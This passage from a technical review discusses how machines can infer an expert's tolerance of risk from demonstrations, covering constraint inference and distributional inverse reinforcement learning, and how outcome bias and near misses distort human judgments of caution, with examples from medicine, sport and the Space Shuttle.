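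The two proposed methods, RS-BC and RS-KT, both require known rewards. RS-BC counts how often the expert took each action in each state with each running total of reward, and acts in the same proportions. RS-KT uses known transition probabilities to find the policy whose distribution of total reward is closest to the one in the demonstrations.

They tested both on 50 small, randomly generated decision problems with simulated experts whose actions depended on the past. Totals could range from 0 to 5. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's distribution.

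| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 |

Ordinary behaviour cloning stopped improving because it doesn't use the running total. When the simulated experts ignored the total too, ordinary cloning did slightly better than both new methods. In a larger problem with 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, because the data contained too few examples of each situation. The estimated distribution that RS-KT starts from had an error of only 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli did not test either method on data from real people.

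RS-KT needs less data in large problems, but it also matches results that were due to the expert's luck. Suppose a crash costs $10,000, the long gap costs $5 in delay, and a driver who always keeps the short gap has made 100 trips without a delay or crash. RS-KT looks for the gap whose results are closest to this record. The short gap's results differ from it by an average of $10 per trip, all from crashes, and the long gap's by $6, of which $5 is delay and $1 is crashes. If its grid is fine enough to register $5, RS-KT will choose the long gap, which the driver never used, while RS-BC will copy the short one.

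Here the mistake makes the machine safer than the driver. If the record contains one crash, RS-KT will choose the short gap, and might choose an even riskier gap if one were available.

A close match can also hide a large difference in accident rates. If a crash reduces the total from 5 to 0, raising the accident rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.0045. That is less than RS-BC's remaining error after 10,000 demonstrations, so a machine could match the expert as closely as RS-BC does and still crash ten times as often.

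### Inferring how variable the rewards are

The distributional IRL of Wu and colleagues infers how variable the rewards are under a risk attitude fixed in advance. It repeats two main steps. One improves the learner's policy according to the fixed risk measure. The other adjusts the rewards so that the expert's totals come as close as possible to dominating the learner's. The expert's totals dominate if, for every amount z, the expert is no more likely than the learner to end up with z or less.

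Anyone who prefers more reward to less would choose a dominating distribution, whether cautious or bold. Adjusting the rewards therefore requires no assumption about risk attitude, but improving the policy does. Wu and colleagues could in theory avoid this assumption by considering every risk measure in a broad family, but the computation would be intractable.

The tests used simulated robots that received random penalties. A running robot, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. From ten demonstrations by a risk-averse expert, the method learned to score 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for behaviour cloning. On a hopping robot, the method scored 886, the expert 892 and behaviour cloning 346.

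They also varied the assumed risk attitude for the running robot. The score fell to 2,851 with CVaR at 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral, and to 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. A badly wrong assumption is therefore easy to detect in a simulation, where the researchers know the true rewards and can use them to score the robot. They couldn't do this with a real expert, whose rewards are unknown.

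Wu and colleagues did have an independent check for mice. They analysed 159 sequences of behaviour from mice exploring an arena, along with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards they inferred correlated at about 0.3 with dopamine levels, and the shapes of the inferred distributions were closer to the dopamine data than those from Bayesian IRL. This modestly supports the inferred rewards, but it is little evidence of how cautious the mice were, because Wu and colleagues assumed the mice's risk attitude.

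The choice of risk measure affects what an analyst infers about the rewards. If a reward follows a normal distribution, its CVaR at 5% is its mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations. Under this measure, a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 is worth the same as a certain loss of 1.06. When an animal avoids a place, an analyst who assumes this measure can conclude that the rewards there are good on average but variable, while one who assumes risk neutrality will conclude that they are poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reward distributions other than the one their method finds may also fit the demonstrations.

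Rare accidents are a problem for this method too. It estimates rewards from the states that appear in the demonstrations, and 100 clean trips contain no crashes, so its estimate of how bad a crash is would come almost entirely from the analyst's prior assumptions.

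## Inferring risk limits from the actions experts avoid

The actions an expert avoids are also evidence, because someone who passes up a better option usually has a reason. Suppose a delivery driver wants only to save time. A road over a bridge takes 10 minutes, but the driver always uses another that takes 15. If we are right about the goal, something on the bridge road must be off limits, perhaps because the van is too heavy. Researchers call this reasoning constraint inference.

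Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. It generates paths that would have achieved the driver's objective better than the demonstrated one while obeying all the known rules, such as how the vehicle moves. Each of these paths must break an unknown rule. The algorithm then divides the map into cells and looks for a way to label them so that every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every better path contains at least one unsafe cell. If the driver uses the first half of the bridge road on another errand, the unsafe cell must be in the second half.

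The expert doesn't have to be perfect. If the driver's routes may take up to 20% longer than the best permitted one, the best permitted route takes at least 12.5 minutes. We can still infer that the 10-minute road is forbidden, but the driver might have overlooked a permitted 13-minute one.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities to infer constraints. Banning an option that the expert never took makes the options they did take more likely. If an unconstrained driver would use a certain bridge half the time, five trips without it are 32 times as probable under a ban. Their algorithm adds the constraint that most increases the probability of the demonstrations, then repeats the process.

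An expert may also avoid something because they can't do it. In Jonnavittula and Losey's *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a person steering a robot arm with a joystick spills coffee in every demonstration because they lack the skill to keep the cup level. A robot that assumes the person could have done anything concludes that they like spilling. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's options becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing, so they recommend underestimating. But when a machine is inferring constraints, learning nothing can be dangerous. If it assumes a driver avoids a steep track only for lack of skill, it won't infer that the track is off limits and may use it.

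### When chance keeps an expert out of danger

These early methods assume that each action has only one possible result, so any path the expert didn't follow is one they chose to avoid. But suppose a road is icy, and each trip on it has a 1% chance of ending in a ditch. A driver who takes it 50 times has a 61% chance of never sliding off. If the driver never does, and cutting across the ditch would have been shorter, these methods will conclude that the ditch is absolutely forbidden, even though the driver accepted a 1% chance of ending up there on every trip.

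If the driver slides off once, Chou and colleagues' method will label the ditch safe, because a demonstrated path went through it. The analyst could discard that trip as a failed demonstration, but that would bring back the absolute ban, and neither answer is close to 1%.

### Chance constraints

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach of Scobee and Sastry to random environments. They assume that the expert obeys a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of reaching a dangerous state must stay below a stated limit. If x is the dangerous state and ψ(x) is its limit, the expert may take an action only if

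P(next state is x | present state, action) ≤ ψ(x)

A limit of 0 rules out every action that could lead to x, and a limit of 1 rules out none. Among the permitted actions, the expert favours those with higher expected reward, based only on what the expert could know at the time.

Lowering the limit rules out more of the actions that the expert didn't take, which makes the ones they did take more probable. The most likely limit is therefore always the lowest one that permits everything the expert did. This limit, ψ(x), is the largest probability of reaching x among all the actions in the demonstrations.

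The probability of an accident comes from a model of the environment, so the inference doesn't depend on whether the accident happened. A driver who takes the icy road has accepted a 1% risk even if they never crash. This removes luck from the inference if the model is right. The expert must also have known the odds, since otherwise the inferred limit again mixes their caution with their beliefs about the risk.

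The rule has one exception, because some situations may offer no action with a risk below the inferred limit. McPherson and colleagues therefore set a floor on the limit. They find the safest action in every situation that could lead to the dangerous state x, and the floor is the highest risk among those actions. But each dangerous state has a single limit that applies everywhere. If one bend carries a 10% risk of ending up in the ditch whatever the driver does, the inferred limit for that ditch is at least 10% on every other approach to it, even for a driver who has never been near the bend.

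The limit also applies to each step separately. If every step of a 50-step trip carried a 1% risk, the driver would obey a 1% limit throughout and still have a 39% chance of an accident. An engineer therefore can't take an acceptable risk level for whole trips directly from ψ.

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world. The expert tried to reach a goal by a short path and could move in eight directions, but each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven. By the fifth iteration, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints in the area that the demonstrations covered. The remaining true constraints lay outside that area, and the sixth constraint the algorithm selected was a false one on the area's boundary. The improvement in fit had already dropped off after the fourth constraint, so a rule that stopped there would have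 avoided the mistake but missed a true constraint.

The test shows that the algorithm can find which states an expert avoids, but not how much risk the expert accepts. McPherson and colleagues fixed the limit at 25% for every true and candidate constraint on a state. In this grid, a move aimed at a neighbouring cell reaches it 90% of the time, and any other move slips into it about 1.4% of the time. Every limit between 1.4% and 90% therefore permits the same moves. If the algorithm had inferred the limit by its own rule, it would have chosen about 1.4% for an expert whose true limit was 25%.

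### Two errors in the inferred limit

The gap can also be large in more realistic cases. Suppose a driver will tolerate a 5% risk of an accident, but we have seen the driver make only three choices, with risks of 1%, 2% and 3%. The rule sets the limit at 3%, so a machine that uses this limit will reject a 4% risk that the driver would have taken.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate the top of a range from the largest value in a sample. If the risks the driver meets and accepts are spread evenly between zero and the limit, three choices of at most 3% are compatible with a limit as high as 8.1% at the usual 5% level. After 30 such choices, the highest compatible limit would be 3.3%. But more observations won't help if the driver never has a reason to take a larger risk. Seeing the driver refuse a risk would be more useful. If they gave up a large saving in time to avoid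 a 6% risk, the limit is probably between 3% and 6%, and the rule's estimate of 3% is at the bottom of that range.

The second error is worse because it makes the inferred limit depend on luck again. The rule requires the probability of an accident on each road, and an analyst may have only the driver's own trips to estimate it from. If the driver makes ten trips on each of the three roads, there is a 54% chance that none of the 30 trips ends in an accident.

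| Source of the accident probabilities | Accidents in 30 trips | Inferred limit |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | any number | 3% |
| Estimated from the trips | none | 0% |
| Estimated from the trips | one | 10% |

A lucky driver seems to tolerate no risk, and one with a single accident seems to tolerate twice as much as they really do. The effect on a machine depends on which probabilities it uses later. A limit of zero will keep it off all three roads if it learns the true probabilities. If it keeps using the estimates from the 30 clean trips, it will assign every road zero risk and may take the 3% road while appearing to meet that limit.

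Using a prior avoids an estimate of zero risk, but after ten trips without incident the Jeffreys prior gives a mean risk of 4.5% on every road, including the one where the true risk is 1%, so analysts need evidence about the danger that is separate from the trip outcomes.

### Limits on average cost

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 methods for inferring constraints and classifies 13 as suitable for random environments. Many of these limit the expected total cost instead of the probability of reaching a particular state. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost is the accident probability per trip. When costs vary in size, a limit on expected cost treats a 1% chance of a cost of 100 the same as a certain cost of 1. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained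 Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which introduced a method for inferring such limits, leaves probabilistic limits to future work.

The rule of McPherson and colleagues can also overestimate an expert's limit when that limit applies to average risk. Suppose a driver accepts an average risk of up to 2% per trip, and can choose between a slow road with a 1% risk and a fast one with a 3% risk. The best plan is to take each road half the time. The largest risk the driver takes on a single trip is then 3%, so the rule sets a limit above the driver's actual limit of 2%.

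Ordinary IRL also fails here. A reward can explain why the driver uses both roads only if it makes them equally good, but then always taking the 3% road is equally good too. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some problems, every reward IRL could infer has an optimal policy that is unsafe.

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, works without information about what each expert wanted, as long as all the experts obeyed the same limits on average harm. It relies on any mixture of safe policies also being safe. If one driver has an accident rate of 1% and another has a rate of 3%, a machine that copies each of them half the time will have a rate of 2%, which must be within the shared limit. CoCoRL therefore treats as safe every policy whose average results fall between those of the demonstrators. Lindner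 and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone. If CoCoRL measures only accident rates, it will reject a rate of 4%, but it will also reject 0.5%, because it has no information that fewer accidents are better.

Like the rule of McPherson and colleagues, CoCoRL never allows more risk than the largest observed in the demonstrations, but its result is meant as a guarantee of safety rather than an estimate of what the experts would tolerate. With enough experts with sufficiently varied goals, the set of policies guaranteed to be safe grows until it contains the best safe policy for any new goal of the same kind. In a driving simulation, the inferred constraints carried over to new tasks, while IRL methods often produced unsafe driving.

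The guarantee assumes that we know each expert's average results. If we estimate them from trips instead, the policies may exceed the limit by some margin. The simplest case has two drivers, one constraint, one measured feature and one decision per trip. In that case, Lindner and colleagues' formula requires about 18,000 trips by each driver to keep the margin below one percentage point with 95% confidence. The formula covers every kind of cost, so it is stricter than necessary for rare accidents, but a few dozen clean trips are far too few under any formula.

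### Constraint inference since 2025

Recent work has made constraint inference more practical but has done little to measure how much risk experts accept. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need to know in advance how the system moves. Its method learns this from the expert's safe trips, generates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. But the constraint must hold with probability 1, and the model predicts only one next state for each action. A model like this, trained on 50 lucky trips on the icy road, would not include the possibility of sliding into the ditch.

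*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) learns a probability that each action is safe, but "safe" here means typical of the expert. If the expert were a tailgater who had avoided crashes by luck, a short following distance would still score highly. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the user chooses the limit on cost, so the demonstrations determine only the cost function.

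A forbidden region inferred from one machine's demonstrations can be unsafe for a machine with different abilities. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an idealised version of constraint inference finds the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it can't swerve, no safe demonstration will show it closer than that to a fallen tree at that speed, so the inferred forbidden region will include the last 25 metres as well as the tree. A lorry travelling at the same speed that brakes at only 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres, so at 30 metres from the tree it would be outside the forbidden region but already certain to crash.

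Choosing which demonstrations to collect can help correct the first error, in which a driver who tolerates a 5% risk is assigned a limit of 3%. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that seeks demonstrations where the constraint is most uncertain, and infers constraints more accurately from far fewer demonstrations. For our driver, the informative choices would involve risks between 3% and 6%, which researchers should probably offer only in a simulator.

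### Risk fields from videos of people

People also show caution by how far apart they keep things. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) recorded seven short videos of a person moving objects around other objects on a table. A model learned from the videos how the distances depended on the objects, such as a cup and a laptop. Since seven videos cover few objects, a language model also rated the danger of about 60,000 pairs of objects. The method multiplies the two results to get a risk field, which assigns a level of risk to every point around an object.

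These levels can be used to rank situations by risk but not to estimate the probability of an accident, because the calculation omits a term. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a distance is safe depends on how often objects come that close in general, including when it is unsafe. Chen and colleagues point out that this frequency can't be calculated without unsafe examples, and they leave it out by assuming that it doesn't depend on the objects.

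The rankings agreed well with people's judgments. In two scenes, the method picked the same least risky and most risky movements as 17 participants. Another 14 people rated robot movements on 16 tasks. Movements planned with the risk field received the best safety rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for movements by a remote human operator. The robot may have looked safer partly because remote control is awkward. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold that determined how much distance the robot kept, so we can't infer from its margins how much risk the person in the videos would accept.

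### What an unbroken vase reveals

Sometimes an observer sees only the present state of things, without the expert's actions or a record of outcomes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that must cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its instructions don't mention the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been avoiding it. The robot's algorithm looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely, taking into account the histories that could have led to it.

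The strength of this evidence depends on how easily vases break. Suppose a careful person never breaks the vase, and a careless one breaks it on 1 crossing in 5. If the vase is unbroken after ten crossings, the evidence favours care by about 9 to 1. If a careless person would break it on only 1 crossing in 1,000, the same ten crossings favour care by 1.01 to 1. Shah and colleagues similarly found that the longer the robot assumes Alice has been active, the more strongly it infers that she wants the vase intact.

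If Alice had no reason to go near a vase, we can't infer anything about her wishes from her leaving it intact. In one test, the vase was far from her route but on the robot's, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it had no more evidence of her wishes from the room, but it avoided the vase because some of the routes she might have taken would have led through it.

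The method also corrects for luck in Alice's past. When one of her actions could have had several results, the calculation weights each one by its probability, because she couldn't have known which would follow. Shah and colleagues had to give the robot the true probabilities. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced these probabilities with learned models that work backwards from the present state. They used the models to teach simulated robots a skill from a single snapshot of an expert.

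## How people judge decisions once they know the outcome

People can also judge an expert's caution directly, by rating the expert's decisions. But they usually know how each decision turned out, and a good result makes the same decision look better, which psychologists call outcome bias. A lucky tailgater will probably get better ratings than one who has crashed, even if both kept the same gap. Experts judge their own decisions this way too, so luck can change what they do next.

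### Same decision, different result

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments that Baron and Hershey ran with students. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw two versions of the case, well apart in the questionnaire, one in which the man survived and one in which he died. The average rating was 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died.

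The table shows the results of the first four experiments. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Good outcome minus bad | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 41 | medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
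| 3 | 40 | gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.9 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 29 | medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 25 | the doctor's competence | 0 to 100 | 3.4 | 0.45 |

The second experiment tested whether outcomes draw attention to particular arguments. A death on the operating table, for example, might make the risk of surgery seem more important. Outcomes had this effect when a doctor had chosen the surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Attention therefore explains only part of the bias.

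In the third, the students judged people who had chosen between gambles. One man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he declined it. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each if the top card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate used each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. Of the 56 students who read about wins, 18 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read about losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

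Some of these students trusted the worse decision maker. If every mix of cards is equally likely at first, drawing one red card from the unknown deck raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%. A classmate who won with that deck should therefore have used it again, while one who lost was right to switch. Both classmates switched, but these students still preferred the winner.

### Larger samples

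*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, following a plan registered in advance. It used only the heart operation, and each person saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect size was 1.10 when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. These effect sizes are not directly comparable with the original ones, because they divide by the variation between people's ratings instead of the variation in the difference between each person's ratings.

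Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned towards ignoring the outcome, whereas 7 of the 8 students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that it should not matter. The students had just seen the same decisions with both good and bad outcomes, which may have made it more obvious that the outcome was irrelevant. Both studies found outcome bias even among people who thought outcomes should not count. In the replication, these participants gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

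*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,058 Americans, has the largest sample. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death. When the same people rated the same versions again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. However, those who read about a success were told that 8% of patients die from the operation, while those who read about a death were told that 2% do. Someone who ignored the outcome should have rated the decision to operate higher when the operation was safer, so the difference in ratings probably understates the bias.

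People also judge machines by results they did not fully control. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong. A supervisor who catches a machine's mistakes may therefore trust the machine more than its advice deserves.

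### Hindsight bias and fair inference

Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated the probability that people who did not know would have given to that result.

After a crash, a rater with hindsight bias might think the driver should have known the lead car was about to brake. A rater with outcome bias might accept that the chance of a crash was 1 in 1,000 and still give the driver a lower rating for having crashed. Baron and Hershey separated the two biases by telling raters the probabilities. When raters have to estimate the danger themselves, both biases can lower the rating.

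Hindsight bias can also distort an estimate of caution. In the earlier gap model, a driver has a caution of 1 if they keep a gap of 39.1 metres and believe that b, the probability of an accident with no gap, is 0.05. If the rater becomes convinced after a crash that the driver must have thought b was 0.5, the rater will infer a caution of only 0.1 from the same gap and see the driver as reckless.

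Outcomes can be fair evidence when the decision maker knew more than the judge, as in the earlier example of the friend's car. Suppose the 8% death rate is an average over two equally common kinds of patient, with risks of 4% and 12%, and only the doctor knows which kind this patient is. If the patient dies, the judge's estimate of the risk the doctor took rises from 8% to 10%, and if the patient survives, it falls to 7.8%. It is therefore reasonable for ratings to differ somewhat with the outcome, but probably not by much.

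Aiyer and colleagues' replication doesn't completely rule out this explanation, because participants may have assumed that the doctor knew more about the patient than the description mentioned. They had less reason to assume this when the patient decided, and the difference in ratings between success and failure was 0.86 points in that case, compared with 1.36 when the doctor decided. This assumption may explain some of the reduction, but people may also blame doctors more.

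Three of Baron and Hershey's experiments are harder to explain this way. In the third, a fair roulette wheel determined the results. In the fourth, the instructions said that the doctor had no further relevant information and would not perform the operation, so the result was not evidence of the doctor's knowledge or surgical skill. For that experiment, Baron and Hershey also excluded ratings from people who thought outcomes should count. In the fifth, the students and the imaginary classmate had the same information about the cards. Participants might still have disbelieved what they read, but Baron and Hershey argue that doing so without good reason would itself be a bias.

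Some participants seemed to think of luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome shows the doctor "has good luck with his decisions". Someone who believes this will expect a lucky driver to stay lucky and will see no reason to look at the gap.

### Rewards for luck in sport

These effects also appear outside questionnaires, in sport. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the post or crossbar. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation. They compared scoring shots with non-scoring ones taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. But the scorers got much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match.

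The journalists have a partial excuse, because a match rating may be meant to include a player's contribution to the result. A coach choosing the next team has less of an excuse, because the scorers did not go on to play better. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), a lucky goal helped a player most when it was critical to the result or when the player was not yet established. Good evidence should change a coach's opinion of a new player more than of a familiar one, but a goal that bounces in off the post is not good evidence about either player.

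In a cruder comparison, American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* found that players who scored from a big chance averaged 67 minutes in the next game, while those who missed averaged 61. Some of that difference may be a reward for skill, because better finishers score more of their chances.

*Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) uses data on more than 76,000 shots from seven European leagues and focuses on those that landed within about one ball's circumference of the edge of the goal. Narrowly scoring raised a player's match rating by 0.57 standard deviations compared with narrowly missing. The increase was 0.81 for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned players. These ratings came from an algorithm, but journalists' ratings had a similar pattern. Raters may therefore misjudge two equally lucky experts by different amounts.

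Coaches also let luck affect how they judge their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, modelled outcome bias as a distorted form of Bayesian updating, in which a judge treats a result as stronger evidence about the decision than it is. The published version tested the model on professional basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow, expected or due to factors beyond the team's control. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American professional football, although it has weakened over time.

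### When a near miss is reassuring

A near miss should usually make us think a driver is riskier. In the earlier example with ten near misses per accident, one near miss is 10-to-1 evidence that the driver is the riskier one. But people often treat a near miss as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from those after a failure, so a manager who escapes disaster by luck has little reason to change.

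In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. People who read the extra paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk from calculated risk.

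This is a problem for anyone who tries to separate caution from belief by asking experts for probabilities. Suppose a driver with a caution of 10 has a few lucky escapes, starts to feel safe and shortens the gap from 62.1 to 39.1 metres, but still says that b is 0.05. An observer who uses that answer will conclude that the driver's caution has fallen from 10 to 1. That matches how the driver now acts, but a reminder of the danger might reverse the change, which we would not expect if the driver had come to care less about crashing.

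*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encourages them to take precautions. The examples included hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

Researchers call a near miss "resilient" when it seems reassuring and "vulnerable" when it seems alarming. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes these mostly as two ways of seeing the same event. The resilient view credits good work with preventing the accident, while the vulnerable view credits luck. People differ in which view they tend to take. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that predicts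 how someone will respond to a near-miss scenario.

Whether a near miss reflects caution or luck often has a correct answer, too. If a driver stops two metres short of the car ahead because they had left enough room, the near miss is some evidence that the gap works. If they stop short only because the lead driver happened to release the brakes, it is evidence that the gap is too small. To find out which it was, a rater should ask what would have happened if the lead driver had kept braking.

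### Learning from a clean record

Even without near misses, experts who rely on their own experience can come to neglect rare harms. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared decisions from description, in which people read the probabilities, with decisions from experience, in which people learn by observing results. Those who read the probabilities tended to give rare events too much weight, while those who observed results tended to give them too little.

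Small samples are part of the reason. Suppose 100 drivers each have an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 per trip and estimate it from their own 500 trips. About 61 of them will have had no accidents and will estimate zero. The other 39 will estimate at least 1 in 500, twice the true rate. The average estimate is right, but most drivers underestimate their risk.

People also underweight rare events when they have more experience. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 110 people did so even though each made 100 choices with feedback and could improve their chance of a bonus by collecting more points. Only £0.50 was at stake, so people may pay more attention to rare events that could kill them.

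A driver's gap can shrink even if the driver reasons correctly. If the cautious driver, who keeps 62.1 metres and crashes on 1 trip in 10,000, starts with the prior close to the US average, 500 clean trips lower the estimated accident rate by a third. If the driver then lowers b in the same proportion, the gap model gives a new gap of 58.1 metres. The driver still expects an accident on 1 trip in 10,000, but the true rate has risen to about 1 in 6,700.

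In this example the driver's belief has changed but their caution has not, though the shorter gap alone would not show this. If drivers' accident rates vary as the prior assumes, the revised belief is reasonable for drivers with clean records as a group, because they are safer on average. It is too optimistic for this driver, whose record was no better than their true accident rate would predict.

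People also seem to anticipate how they will feel about a decision once they know the outcome. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people pay more to improve a good chance of success than to improve a poor one by the same amount, because they expect to feel better about the expense if they succeed. They model this as

willingness to pay = (1 − a) × improvement in expected value + a × final expected value

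where a is the weight people put on the result they expect. If a is 0.2 and the prize is $10, people will pay $2.60 to raise their chance of winning from 80% to 90%, but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%.

If this also applies to preventing harm, we can't measure caution just by asking what someone will pay for a ten-point reduction in risk. The same person would look more than twice as cautious for a reduction from 20% to 10% as for one from 90% to 80%. These experiments were about winning prizes, though, and people may think differently about avoiding accidents.

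### The Space Shuttle

The Challenger accident of 1986 shows how a series of successful flights can make a known danger seem acceptable. Feynman criticised the supposed safety margin in the booster seals. He also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and the 24 successful flights before it could hardly settle this disagreement. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the Shuttle had a 79% chance of completing them all safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, success was almost certain. The 24 successes therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1, while the loss on the next flight favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1.

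The damage to the seals was much more informative than the number of safe flights. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that all four earlier launches with seals at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold launches would be among the seven damaged ones only about 1 time in 300. But managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear effect of temperature, and they launched Challenger with its seals at roughly 31°F.

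We can criticise the decision to launch Challenger without outcome bias, because the temperature data existed before the launch and the same criticism would apply if the shuttle had returned safely. It is harder to say how clearly the managers could have seen the danger, because anyone who now reads the warnings they received knows which one mattered. Baron and Hershey point out that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry for policy decisions that turn out well, so we seldom learn how often people ignored similar warnings without harm.

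The Shuttle then flew 87 successful missions before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, foam broke a hole in the wing. The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

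### Remedies

The most reliable remedy for outcome bias is to have people rate decisions before they know the outcome. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) asked 46 parents to rate other parents' decisions about matters such as vaccination and sport. Each parent rated every decision with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome. The difference in ratings between good and bad outcomes had an effect size of 1.69. Compared with giving no outcome, a good outcome sometimes changed ratings more than a bad one did. For one kind of important decision, a bad outcome made no significant difference.

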